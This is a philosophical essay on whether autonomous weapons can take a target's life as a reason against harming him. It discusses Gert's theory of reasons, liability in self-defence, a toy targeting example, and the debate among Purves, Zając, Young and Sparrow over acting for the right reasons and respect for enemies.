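# Can an Autonomous Weapon Have Reasons Not to Harm?

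## What counts as a reason against harming someone

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) similarly characterises such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the characterisation in the group's later draft report "workable and principled" and asked governments not to weaken it.

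The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) sorts weapons by the role a human plays in operating them. A pistol is "in the loop" because it does nothing until a person pulls the trigger. An "on the loop" weapon operates partly on its own, and a person can step in. An "out of the loop" weapon picks and engages targets on its own once activated. A sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in a given area is out of the loop even though its commander can switch it off, and so are the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. Those two mainly shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, and the moral questions are harder when the target is a person.

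A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person decides whether to attack. The same recognition program could be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, so the difference is who decides and has little to do with how sophisticated the software is.

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs how parties may use force in armed conflict. A lawful target is a person or object that this law permits a party to attack. Enemy soldiers usually are lawful targets and civilians usually are not. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns mistakes about who is a lawful target, such as a machine taking a farmer for a fighter. But a question remains when the machine makes no mistake. A soldier can hold fire, which means choosing not to attack a lawful target he is able to attack, and he may do so because the person would die.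 Could a machine hold fire for that reason, or could it only behave as if it did? Asking this properly requires a few distinctions from the philosophy of reasons.

### Having a reason and acting on it

A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is the consideration an agent acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If the minister brings it in to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, she does what the normative reason favours, but the children's health is not her motivating reason.

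Ignorance can also cause a person's motivating and normative reasons to differ. In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) imagines jumping into a canal because of a false belief. The jumper has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed, the ice is a normative reason not to jump, but it doesn't motivate him.

A sniper might let an enemy soldier go because cartridges are running low. The soldier's life is a normative reason against shooting him, but it plays no part in the sniper's decision, and counting the shots fired would not reveal this.

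Philosophers often distinguish a third kind, the explanatory reason. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but his motivating reason is the supposed infidelity itself. The distinction matters for machines because their behaviour always has some explanation. If a weapon does not fire because a number in its memory fell below a threshold, we have an explanatory reason but still don't know whether the weapon had a motivating one.

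Most reasons are pro tanto, meaning that they have weight but other reasons can outweigh them. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a joke is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but it will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. If the joke is funny enough, one may tell it, but the embarrassment still counts against telling it. A person can also be guided by a reason he acts against. In another example, someone vacuums early in the morning although it will disturb a considerate neighbour. She does not act *for* that reason, but if she gave the neighbour's sleep some weight in deciding, it arguably guided her.

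Taking something as a reason means treating it as counting for or against an action, and acting on it as such. Giving it weight counts as acting on it, even if the decision goes the other way. So a soldier may take another man's life as a reason against shooting him and still shoot. A soldier may also hold fire without having taken the man's life as a reason. Philosophers of action disagree about what this "taking" consists in and whether it requires a belief about reasons.

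### Permitting and requiring

The philosopher Joshua Gert rejects the picture of reasons as weights on a pair of scales, with the heavier side determining what the agent must do. Suikkanen (2004) sets out Gert's main example in *Normativity of Reasons* before criticising it. Forty children face starvation and disease, and someone could save them by smuggling food and medicine through a war zone. Risking one's life for nothing would be irrational, but risking it for the children is perfectly rational, so their need must be a strong reason. But if giving $200 to charity would save forty children just as surely, most people who keep the money may be selfish, yet nobody calls them irrational, so the same need looks like a weak reason.

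The two judgements are inconsistent if all reasons are weighed on a single scale. If it is rational to take the risk, the children's need must weigh at least as much as the danger to one's life. If it is rational to keep the money, the $200 must weigh at least as much as the children's need. Then $200 would weigh at least as much as the danger to one's life, which is absurd.

In his article *Requiring and justifying*, Gert answers that reasons have two separable dimensions of strength. Justifying strength is the power to make an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Requiring strength is the power to make it impermissible to leave an act undone. The children's need has a great deal of justifying strength and little requiring strength. Gert developed the theory in his 2004 book *Brute Rationality*, whose central claim, according to Christian Miller's review, is that a justification never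 becomes a requirement merely by growing stronger. In *Fitting the view into the contemporary debate* (2009), Gert concludes from the theory that a rational agent need not always act on the stronger of two opposed reasons.

Gert writes about rationality, but other philosophers have applied the idea to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* states the resulting rule: an act is permissible when its justifying weight is not outweighed by the requiring weight of any alternative. It considers a bystander who can save a child from a burning building, but only by suffering severe burns. The example gives the burns a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, and gives the child's life 100 of each. Staying outside is permissible because the burns' justifying weight (500) exceeds the life's requiring weight (100). Going in is also permissible because the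 life's justifying weight (100) exceeds the burns' requiring weight (5). The bystander may therefore do either, even though the reasons for the two options are not tied.

Some considerations seem to justify an act without requiring it. Gert's example is consent, which can make an otherwise immoral act acceptable but does not by itself oblige anyone to perform it. The fact that a man is an enemy combatant seems to work the same way. It makes attacking him permissible, but an obligation to attack him would have to come from something else, such as an order or the needs of comrades.

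Suikkanen's best counterexample to Gert's theory is a man who will not throw a rope to someone drowning beside him, though it would involve no risk and hardly any effort. The man's reasoning seems faulty, as well as his character, so other people's needs can apparently require an act and not only justify it. Gert accepts this, but replies that the requiring strength of those needs is much smaller than their justifying strength. Suikkanen also finds it suspicious that whatever can require an act can apparently also justify it, when the two strengths are supposedly independent. Ruth Chang explains the same freedom of choice without two strengths. She argues that some reasons are "on a par", meaning that neither is weightier and yet they are not exactly equal, so a small improvement on one side does not settle the matter. The question about weapons does not require choosing between Gert and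 Chang, because both accept that an agent can have good reason to do something and still be free not to do it, as when a soldier may shoot but need not.

### Two ways a fact can speak against a strike

Suppose a drone crew is about to attack a man they take for an enemy fighter, and a clearer image shows a civilian. The case for killing him collapses. Nothing outweighed it, because the fact on which it rested was never a fact. Or suppose he really is a fighter and he surrenders. Then the case did exist and has now gone. A fact that removes the justification for harm in either way is a defeater. (Philosophers often use the word more broadly, so that a reason can also "defeat" another simply by outweighing it. The narrow sense is the useful one here.)

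A reason against harming someone is a consideration that counts against the harm even when the harm is permissible. The obvious candidate is the value of the enemy soldier's own life. If he is a combatant who has not surrendered, no civilian is near and the attack serves a purpose, the attack is fully justified, but he will still lose his life.

Someone might reply that once a person becomes a legitimate target, his life no longer counts as a reason against killing him. *Weighing Reasons* distinguishes disablers from attenuators. A disabler stops something from being a reason at all, as coercion does to a promise, while an attenuator only reduces a reason's weight. The disagreement is over whether becoming a legitimate target disables the reason not to kill someone or only attenuates it.

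The ethics of self-defence gives fairly good grounds for thinking that liability weakens the reason against harming someone without removing it. Philosophers say that a person is liable to harm when he lacks a right against it in the circumstances, typically because he is responsible for an unjust threat. Suppose an attacker is liable to be killed, but his victim can stop him just as surely by breaking his arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains that it would then be wrong to kill him. His interests do count for less, though. A victim may push an attacker off a ledge, breaking the attacker's leg, even if the victim could have escaped by jumping and breaking his own arm. On one influential view, which the encyclopedia associates with Seth Lazar and Jeff McMahan, the victim must choose the option with the least harm after discounting harm to the liable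 person.

Suppose a broken leg is 10 units of harm, a broken arm 6 and death 100, and harm to the attacker counts at half. The push, which breaks his leg, counts as 5 and the jump, which breaks an arm, counts as 6, so the push is allowed. Killing the attacker counts as 50, so it is not allowed. If his interests counted for nothing, killing him and breaking his leg would both count as zero, and there would be no reason to prefer breaking his leg.

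Philosophers who reject the discounting view still tend to agree that needlessly harming an attacker is wrong in some way. Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong argue that even a culpable attacker retains a "humanitarian right" not to suffer serious harm when others can avoid harming him without much sacrifice. Others hold that needless killing is impersonally wrong, though it does not wrong the attacker himself.

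The examples don't quite prove the point for war, because they compare ways of stopping a threat. One could insist that the attacker's life counts when choosing between means but stops counting when only one is left. That would be odd, though, and anyone who holds this view needs to explain why the life stops counting. Being a lawful target is also different from being morally liable to attack. On the widely held view that liability requires responsibility for an unjust threat, a soldier who fights only in a just cause may not be liable, even though the law permits his enemies to attack him. If so, the reason against killing him is even stronger.

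### The man at the stream

An enemy soldier is washing alone at a stream, some way from his unit. A weapon overhead estimates a 0.97 probability that he is a combatant. Nobody else is near enough to be hurt. The weapon might follow either of two rules.

A weapon following Rule A attacks if the probability that the target is a combatant is at least 0.90 and the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage.

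Rule B keeps both tests and adds another. It attacks only if

*advantage − civilian harm − weight of the target's own life > 0.*

We can set civilian harm at 0 and give the man's life a weight of 1, leaving the 3 per cent chance that he is a civilian to the probability test. The units are arbitrary, and putting lives and military advantage on one scale is a large assumption.

| Military advantage | Rule A | Rule B |
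| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | attacks | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, attacks |
| 0.5 | attacks | 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5, holds fire |

Both rules take account of defeaters. If a better image shows a shepherd in an old army jacket and the probability drops to 0.40, neither rule leads to an attack. Better sensors would make both rules more accurate, but they would not make Rule A give any weight to the soldier's life. Even with the probability at 1.00, Rule A leads to an attack for any advantage, however slight. Its proportionality test does not protect him, because it covers only harm to civilians. Rule A lacks the second test that moral philosophers commonly apply to the harm done to the liable person himself, which is why one may not kill someone to stop him from slapping you.

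Rule B is still cruder than the moral situation it imitates, because it gives one verdict for each sum, while a soldier may be free to go either way. To see this using Gert's two strengths, suppose the man's life justifies holding fire with a strength of 5 and requires it with a strength of 1, while the advantage justifies an attack at its full value and requires one at half its value. At an advantage of 0.5, attacking is impermissible because 0.5 is less than 1. At 2, attacking is permissible, and so is holding fire, because 5 is more than half of 2. Attacking becomes obligatory only above 10. A person may choose between 1 and 10, but Rule B's only verdict at 2 is to attack. A designer could program the wider range, but the weapon would still have to either attack or hold fire, so the designer would need to add a further instruction or a random draw.

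The example also helps to keep apart three questions that discussions of autonomous weapons tend to run together.

An engineer can find out whether a factor counts against harm in the weapon's calculation by reading the code, or by changing the factor's weight and watching what the weapon does. The soldier's life counts against harm under Rule B but not under Rule A. Whether it counts in real targeting software is a factual question about each particular system.

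The arithmetic doesn't show whether the machine takes that factor as a reason. If the 1 in Rule B stood for the price of the missile instead of the value of a life, the designer's purpose would be different but every output would be the same, so the weapon's behaviour at the stream can't show which purpose the designer had. This is the difference between producing morally acceptable outputs (moral performance) and producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable (moral competence). In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) discusses a "moral room", adapted from John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone answers moral problems by following a rulebook. Eggert finds this an unsatisfying model of moral agency because, she argues, complying with a duty involves knowing that one is under a constraint. It is open to argument whether she is right and whether every machine is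 in the position of the person in the room, and Rule B doesn't settle either question.

Eggert points out that a strike can be permissible without giving the person targeted what others owe him. A permissible act can wrong its victim, as when someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and kills a workman on the other track, who had every right not to die. On some views, an act can also be impermissible without wronging the person it harms, as when someone gratuitously kills a liable attacker. Suppose Rule B attacks the man at the stream at an advantage of 2. If others owed him only not to kill him for too little, he may have received what he was owed. If they owed him a decision by someone able to grasp what his death would mean, the weight of 1 does not show that he got one, though perhaps the people who chose that weight, months earlier and with no particular man in view, gave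 him part of it. Having a human fire the shot does not guarantee that he gets what he is owed either, because a soldier can take the man's life entirely seriously, misjudge what the shot would gain, and kill him for almost nothing.

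## Philosophical arguments: whether a machine can act for reasons

Rule B subtracts 1 for the life of the man at the stream, but the arithmetic leaves open whether the weapon takes his life as a reason against killing him. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that it does not, because a machine takes nothing as a reason. They want an objection to autonomous weapons that would survive improvements in the technology, so they grant for the sake of argument that the weapons decide as well as soldiers do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

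1. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must either have a belief and a desire that lead to the act, or take some consideration as a reason for it.
3. An autonomous weapon has no beliefs or desires, and it takes nothing as a reason.
4. So an autonomous weapon does not act for reasons, and therefore cannot act for the right ones.
5. So there is a moral objection to letting it decide whom to kill.

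They have in mind narrow systems that are much more capable than the Phalanx guns navies use today. Such a weapon might make decisions that puzzle its creators, but it couldn't play chess or hold a conversation.

The demand for right reasons comes from just war theory, which requires states to go to war with a right intention. Purves and his co-authors extend the requirement to the individual soldier, and they cite Augustine and Aquinas, who both cared about the state of a soldier's will when he kills. They argue that a soldier's private motives still matter when he acts for the state, just as we still judge a police officer's motives when she carries out her official duties.

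### Two models of acting for a reason

On the belief-desire model associated with Donald Davidson, an agent acts for a reason when a desire and a matching belief together lead to the act. A soldier wants to protect a village and believes that shooting a machine-gunner will protect it, so he shoots. The belief would not move him without the desire, and he would have no cause to shoot this man in particular without the belief.

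The other model requires the agent to take something as a reason, and its defenders include Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard, Warren Quinn and Christine Korsgaard. The two models can differ on the same case. Suppose a man has a desire to straighten every crooked picture he passes, and he believes that the one in front of him is crooked. This desire and belief explain why he straightens it. But if he sees nothing that counts in favor of straightening it, he has not taken anything as a reason.

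For T. M. Scanlon, taking a consideration to be a reason is basically having a belief-like attitude that it counts as one. For Mark Schroeder, the consideration has to strike the agent as salient, so that he finds himself thinking about it when he thinks about the act. Purves and colleagues hold that a machine can manifest neither attitude. Software can give one input more influence than another, which is a little like salience, but they read Schroeder as requiring the agent to hold the consideration before his mind.

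The argument therefore does not depend on which model is right, as long as the weapon satisfies neither. To show this, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that beliefs and desires probably require phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the creature that has them. Semler (2025) disputes this in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but the belief doesn't feel like anything. The main theories of belief define it by what it represents, by the behaviour it makes sense of or by its causal role, and none of these requires an experience. A popular theory of desire likewise defines it by its part in producing action.

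If Semler is right, a weapon's lack of consciousness does not prove that it lacks beliefs and desires. But there is a simpler reason to deny that the weapon at the stream has them. Its figure of 0.97 is used in only one calculation, whereas a soldier who believes that the man is a combatant will also take cover, warn his friends, and be surprised to find a shepherd's crook beside the body. Even someone who thinks that beliefs are defined by their causal role would have to use the word very loosely to call the figure a belief. The third premise is therefore plausible for the narrow weapons that Purves and his co-authors describe, but much less secure as a claim about every possible machine.

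In a footnote to *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) objects that machines will have reasons for their decisions, though not human-like or easily determined ones. This is true of explanatory reasons, which merely explain what happened, but the argument concerns motivating reasons, those for which an agent acts. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis also distinguishes the two. For example, oversleeping may explain why someone missed a lecture, but it is not a reason for which he missed it.

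### The racist soldier and the sociopathic soldier

Even if an autonomous weapon acts for no reasons, someone has to show that this matters. Purves and colleagues use two imaginary soldiers.

The first is a racist who enlists in a just war, such as a war of self-defence, because he hates the enemy's people. He follows all the rules and kills only lawful targets. They think most people would still find it wrong to deploy him, probably because he acts for the wrong reasons.

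The racist soldier is a poor comparison for a weapon, because a weapon doesn't hate anyone. The second soldier is a sociopath, who also follows the rules but is unmoved by the killing. He has no bad motive, but he doesn't respond to the moral reasons that bear on taking a life. If it would be wrong to deploy him as well, then lacking the right reasons is enough for an objection, and the weapon lacks them too.

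The comparison is not exact. A sociopath who shoots because his sergeant told him to, or because he wants to keep his job, still acts for a reason. He lacks moral reasons, whereas the weapon is supposed to lack reasons altogether. This probably doesn't weaken the argument, since a weapon with no reasons has no moral ones either. But the case tests people's reaction to a man with the wrong reasons, and people have little experience reacting to an agent with none.

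Scientists also disagree about what psychopaths lack. Some think psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, while others think they recognise moral facts but are not moved by them. Purves and his co-authors adopt the first view for their example. On the second view, the psychopath is almost the reverse of Rule B. He knows that the man's life counts, but this knowledge doesn't affect what he does. Under Rule B, the number standing for the man's life can stop an attack, even though the weapon doesn't know that his life counts.

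In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) distrusts the intuition about the sociopath. The example stipulates that he will always obey the rules, but in real life nobody could be sure of this, and a reader who recoils may be thinking of the atrocity he is likely to commit one day. One might actually be certain that a simple enough weapon would always obey the rules. Zając also asks who would replace the sociopath. If nobody does, the just side is weaker, and if a decent young idealist does, the war puts his life and character at risk.

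These are good questions, but they don't settle the case of the racist soldier, which depends less on what he might do later. If an army sent him on a single mission, under close supervision, and discharged him the same evening, many people would still think it should have picked somebody else, perhaps because the army endorses his hatred by using it. Purves and colleagues consider an official policy of deploying racist soldiers, in which case the state quite clearly shares the fault. They similarly distinguish between an army foreseeing that a few sociopaths will get through its screening and an army deciding to fill its ranks with them. Buying thousands of autonomous weapons would be a decision of the second kind.

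### An objection that other reasons can outweigh

Purves and colleagues think there is a strong pro tanto reason against using autonomous weapons to make life-or-death decisions. They do not argue for an absolute prohibition, because they think other considerations could outweigh that reason, for example if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. Critics sometimes present this conclusion as stronger than it is.

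A soldier can get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a farmer for a fighter, or judge correctly but carry out the decision badly, for example by firing too late. Machines may well do better on both counts, as they don't get tired, bored or angry. This wouldn't weaken the objection that machines can't act for reasons, but it would be a separate argument for using them. Suppose soldiers in some operation would kill ten civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill two. It is hard to believe that soldiers' ability to act for reasons would justify eight more deaths. The objection might matter more where the difference in accuracy is small, or where only combatants are at risk.

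Taken on its own, the objection can look odd when applied to landmines. An ordinary mine doesn't choose its victims. A mine that could tell soldiers from children would choose them, but not for the right reasons, so the objection counts only against the second mine. Purves and colleagues accept this, but add that the second mine would be morally better in another respect, because it would spare the children, and that the two considerations have to be weighed against each other.

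Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that there is very good reason to think the argument unsound. Simpson's target is the claim that deploying the weapons is morally impermissible, even once they make moral decisions as well as humans do. An argument could refute that claim without refuting the weaker, pro tanto version. To refute both, a critic would have to show that the machine's lack of reasons doesn't matter morally, or that the machine does have reasons.

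The same gap weakens a more elaborate refutation. Madock imagines an ideal war in which nations agree to keep all their soldiers at home and let autonomous weapons fight each other in a zone without civilians, rather like a duel between champions. Nobody dies, so the war must be permissible. But the weapons still don't act for the right reasons, so the argument seems to imply that the war is impermissible, and Madock concludes that we should reject the argument. (He is not recommending the weapons. He thinks that philosophers have so far failed to identify what is wrong with them.)

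There are two problems with this. First, if the objection is only pro tanto, a war with no deaths is a clear example of something that outweighs it, so there is no contradiction. Second, the objection concerns machines that decide whether people live or die, and no machine in Madock's war does that, so the objection does not apply. The example does show that nobody minds a machine acting without reasons when it shoots at another machine, so the concern must be about the people a machine might shoot at.

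### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

Purves and colleagues also argue, without appealing to beliefs or desires, that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement. In their view, it could do so only if someone could write moral judgement down as a set of rules, and nobody can.

The claim that moral judgement resists codification goes back to Aristotle, and John McDowell gave it its best-known modern statement in 1979. McDowell thought that however carefully a moral code was written, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that morality needs general principles at all. Many philosophers who favour principles also think judgement is indispensable. Mill wrote that every rule of conduct needs exceptions. W. D. Ross listed several basic duties and left it to judgement to decide which is most pressing on a given occasion. Brad Hooker,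 who thinks that right acts are those that the best set of rules allows, says that seeing whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination.

McDowell claims that no list of rules gives the right answer every time. Hooker argues that even a perfect list would take judgement to use. For example, one rule forbids attacking someone who is surrendering. If a man raises one arm while holding a rifle in the other hand, he may be surrendering, waving to a friend or shading his eyes. A further rule about raised arms would help with this man, but not with one who has dropped his rifle and is running.

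Nearly all of this depends on the machine following rules that its programmers wrote. The makers of a learned system instead collect many examples, such as images that people have labelled as showing a surrender or not. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the system until its answers match the labels, without anyone writing a rule about raised arms. Such a system may correctly classify the man who shades his eyes, even though none of its makers could say how to tell that he isn't surrendering.

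A defender of the argument could reply that the learned system still follows rules, because a computer only carries out instructions. That is true in a sense, but McDowell denied that anyone could sum up what virtue requires in rules that a person could state and follow. A file of a billion numbers is not such a summary. If it counted as one, the defender would have to show that no computation could match good judgement, and the fact that moral rules have exceptions doesn't show that. Hubert Dreyfus, on whom Purves and colleagues also draw, attacked the broader assumption that formal rules can reproduce complex human behaviour. But learned systems have since come to do much of what people used to call tacit or intuitive, so his scepticism needs more support than it once did.

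Correct test results don't show what a system has learned from its training. A system that classifies every test image correctly may have learned what surrender looks like, or only that people in the surrender pictures are usually standing in daylight. Similarly, it may have learned never to attack civilians, or to avoid attacking them unless the target is valuable enough. Its answers would be the same in both cases until a valuable enough target came along. People can at least inspect written rules. Learning therefore makes the uncodifiability argument much weaker, but it also makes it harder to know what a particular weapon is responding to.

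Machine learning does less to weaken the argument about acting for reasons. Purves and colleagues rest that argument partly on rules too, writing that a machine "simply manifests an automated response" fixed by the rules that its programmers gave it. That description no longer fits many systems. It was also never the best support for the argument, because a soldier's decision might be fixed entirely by the state of his brain, and most philosophers would not conclude that he acted for no reason. The third premise is better supported by the weapon's lack of the attitudes needed to act for a reason, and training a classifier on a million images need not give it any attitude towards the people in them.

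### No right reasons and no wrong ones

Two of the three original authors have since raised a difficulty for their own argument. Skerker and colleagues point out that a weapon that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, such as hatred, revenge or boredom. A weapon would therefore always fail if soldiers are required to act for the right reasons, but always pass if they are required only to avoid acting for the wrong ones. They add that the result also depends on why most soldiers kill. If most of them do it from evil motives, concern about wrong reasons would be a ground for welcoming machines.

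Young (2022) argues in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason are morally preferable to regular troops, who don't always act ideally, even when those troops are likely to act for the right reason. Only ideal troops, who could be relied on to act for the right reasons, would be preferable on this ground. Even then, Young thinks the lives that autonomous weapons might save could make the weapons preferable overall.

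Suppose soldiers kill for the wrong reasons in 30 cases out of 100 and for the right reasons in the other 70, while weapons kill for no reason in all 100. If killing for the right reasons is faultless, the weapons' total fault is lower only if killing for no reason is less than 30% as bad as killing for the wrong reasons. If the soldiers had the wrong reasons in just 10 cases, it would have to be less than 10% as bad. Ideal troops would have a total fault of zero, so the weapons could not have a lower total, which is Young's exception.

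So anyone who prefers weapons over troops who usually act well has to think that killing for no reason is hardly a fault. The example of the sociopathic soldier was meant to make us doubt that. Someone who finds the sociopath nearly as disturbing as the racist will put *n* close to 1 and prefer any army in which a fair number of soldiers act decently, while someone who finds him merely strange will side with Young. The reply from wrong reasons therefore doesn't refute the original argument by itself, but it shows that the argument depends much more on the example of the sociopath than on that of the racist.

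The argument also depends on facts about soldiers. Zając lists motives for joining up and fighting that have little to do with justice, including adventure, glory, a wage, family tradition and a fascination with violence. Zając says that if we held everyone to the standard of right reasons, most soldiers on the just side of most wars should never have served. This inference is probably too hasty, because a man may enlist for the wage and still fire because the person in front of him is about to kill his friend. Motives for being in an army are fairly easy to collect, but the relevant reasons are those for taking a particular shot, which may be better or worse than the reasons for enlisting.

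### What the act is worth and what the agent deserves

Zając's main objection is that the argument fails to assess separately how good an action's outcome is, how much credit the agent deserves for it, and what it reveals about his character. When the sociopath shoots an aggressor who is attacking a village, the outcome is good, he deserves no credit, and we learn something unpleasant about him. But nobody would tell him to stop. One could only advise him to carry on and feel differently about it, and Zając concludes that the problem is with the man and not with what he does. A weapon has no character and no claim to credit, so only the outcome is left to assess.

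If a finance minister taxes sugary drinks to help her husband's company, the tax will still reduce child obesity, and we can think badly of her without wanting it repealed. Purves and colleagues say their objection to autonomous weapons can be recast in terms of Julia Markovits's account, on which an act is morally worthy when the agent does it for the very reasons that make it right. A weapon's acts would then never be morally worthy. But the minister's tax isn't morally worthy either, and it is still a good tax. The objection therefore needs a further argument to show why an act's lack of moral worth counts against the act.

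The value of some acts depends partly on the motive behind them. Flowers, for example, are worth much less to the person who receives them if the giver brought them to win a bet. Purves and his co-authors suggest that many acts in war may be similar. Zając answers that saving a country from invasion is different, because the country gets what it needs whatever the motive. He is surely right about the country, but the person who gets shot gains nothing from the outcome. If someone owes him anything, it might include a certain kind of consideration before he dies. So Zając's distinction answers the objection only if nobody owes the target anything beyond a lawful attack.

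General theories of permissible killing divide over the same question. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes two traditions. One, which comes from Aquinas, focuses on the intentions of the person who uses force, and the other on whether the target is liable to attack. Leveringhaus uses the contrast to question whether killing is permissible only if we can hold someone responsible for it, but the contrast also applies to reasons. On the target-centred view, a weapon that acts for no reason may kill permissibly, since the target's liability does not depend on the weapon's internal workings. The first premise of the argument belongs to the Thomist tradition, and someone who rejects that tradition has little reason to accept it.

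Zając also thinks that intentions matter more for wars than for single shots. A real humanitarian intervention and a geopolitical show of force will usually differ in many visible ways, because people make thousands of decisions during a war and their aims affect all of them. A sniper who saves a civilian by shooting a war criminal fires the same shot whether he acts from mercy or cruelty. Zając is right about the single shot, but a soldier also makes many decisions over a long deployment, and his reasons will show in some of them, such as whether he ever holds fire when he doesn't have to.

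### What the argument implies for holding fire

The argument applies to attacking as much as to holding fire. If an autonomous weapon takes nothing as a reason, then it does not take the fact that the man at the stream is a combatant as a reason to attack him, any more than it would take his life as a reason to spare him.

The apparent asymmetry between reasons to attack and reasons to hold fire comes from comparing two different abilities, registering a consideration and taking it as a reason. People say that a weapon can register that the man is a combatant but cannot take his life as a reason. But Rule B also registers his life, in the thin sense that a number represents it and affects the result. To take his being a combatant as a reason for killing him, the weapon would have to see some point in defeating his side. Taking a consideration as a reason is harder than registering it, whether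 it favors attacking or holding fire, so this comparison does not show that machines are worse placed to hold fire than to attack.

One possible argument concerns cases where the reasons for attacking justify an attack without requiring it, so a soldier is free to hold fire. On the target-centred view, the facts about the man at the stream permit an attack whether or not anyone acts on them, but they do not settle whether he lives. The argument is that he will live only if someone gives his life some weight. A weapon without reasons can do everything a permissible attack needs, but it lacks what would lead a soldier to spare him. However, he would also be spared under Rule B when the advantage is 0.5, and a random draw might spare him when it is 2. The asymmetry between attacking and sparing therefore holds only if it matters *why* he is spared, which may not matter very much to the man himself.

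Another possibility is that reasons not to harm require more understanding than reasons to attack. Skerker and colleagues argue that artificial agents cannot understand the value of human life, because they have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. Recognising a uniform does not seem to require that understanding. A soldier who kills for the *right* reasons does need it, since he is usually protecting somebody, but he can also attack for a reason that does not require it, such as an order. Sparing a man for his own sake always requires it. So a machine that could treat orders as reasons, but could not understand the value of a life, would have reasons to attack and none of its own to hold back. Anyone who accepts the 2015 argument cannot appeal to this asymmetry, though, because on that argument the machine does not treat orders as reasons either.

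Timing offers better support, and it doesn't depend on any theory of machine minds. The people who launch a weapon can have reasons for the attack hours in advance and about a whole class of targets. For example, they may want to hold a bridge and believe that destroying enemy patrols will help. But many reasons against killing a particular man come up only once he is in view, alone and washing. A soldier who is there can take them into account, but nobody can if no human is in the loop. Leveringhaus has argued similarly that humans can no longer revise a decision to kill when artificial agency replaces human agency at the point where force is delivered.

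The designers could anticipate some of these reasons and write them in, as the designer of Rule B did, but they would be doing so for people they had never seen. Older weapons raise the same problem to a degree, since a gun crew firing at a map reference cannot call back the shell and may never see whom it hits. Leveringhaus does not think the argument shows that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant. But a shell is usually in the air for a minute or two at most, while a weapon that circles for six hours may find a man who was asleep in his camp when its crew launched it.

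## Philosophical arguments: what a targeted person is owed

Some philosophers think the men the circling weapon attacks have a complaint even if a conscientious soldier would have attacked them too. On this view, a reason against harming someone is a claim that person holds against whoever might harm him, not only a fact to weigh in a decision. If a man owes his neighbour $100 and the wind blows a stray $100 through the neighbour's window, the neighbour has the right amount of money, but the man still hasn't paid him. Similarly, a weapon could produce the right output without anyone having given the target what they owed him.

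The philosophers in this debate accept that soldiers may kill lawful targets, so what a targeted person is owed must concern how the decision to kill him is made.

### Respect for an enemy

The usual starting point is Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972). Nagel argues that whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject". The act should show an attitude to him and not only to the situation, and he should be able to recognise that he is the object of that attitude. Killing can meet this standard, as when a soldier fires at a machine-gunner in response to what the machine-gunner is doing. A bomber crew that burns down the machine-gunner's home town to discourage his government does not meet it, because the crew is using other people's lives to get at an army.

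Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, applies the idea to autonomous weapons. He is more favourable to them than many critics, and thinks they could reliably tell military from civilian targets where there are few civilians, as in submarine warfare or air combat. But he thinks something would still be wrong, because distinguishing combatants from civilians is more than a sorting task. The attacker has to acknowledge the features that make this person a target, and so acknowledge that the person might have had a right not to be attacked. When a machine decides to attack, he argues, that relationship between attacker and target is missing, and in a sense nobody has decided whether the target should live or die.

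Sparrow then admits that this treats the robot as the killer. Unless the robot is a real moral agent, we could equally regard it as a tool that an officer uses to kill people. The relationship would then be between the officer and the targets. The officer doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away. Who will die may still be unsettled when the robot is launched, but the same is true when someone lays a landmine. If respect is possible with these weapons, it is hard to see why it should be impossible with a robot.

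He doesn't give up the point entirely, because the more people praise a weapon for making complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it simply carries out the officer's intention. But he suspects that this reply needs a richer notion of autonomy than the one he started with, and he grants that some planned weapons would have no agency at all.

Sparrow therefore relies on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but it is wrong because it expresses contempt, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on what people in a society think. He believes most people already see killing by robot as treating human beings like vermin. If so, an officer who sends a robot shows disrespect, whatever he privately feels. This holds even though a robot's missile kills in the same way as a helicopter's, because the officer's means of killing is the whole robot.

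This is a much weaker argument. If people got used to the weapons, the disrespect would disappear, so the argument can't show whether they *ought* to get used to them. Zając also objects to the comparison with vermin, because nobody lets vermin surrender or treats their wounds, and a weapon that follows the law of war would have to respect surrender and injury.

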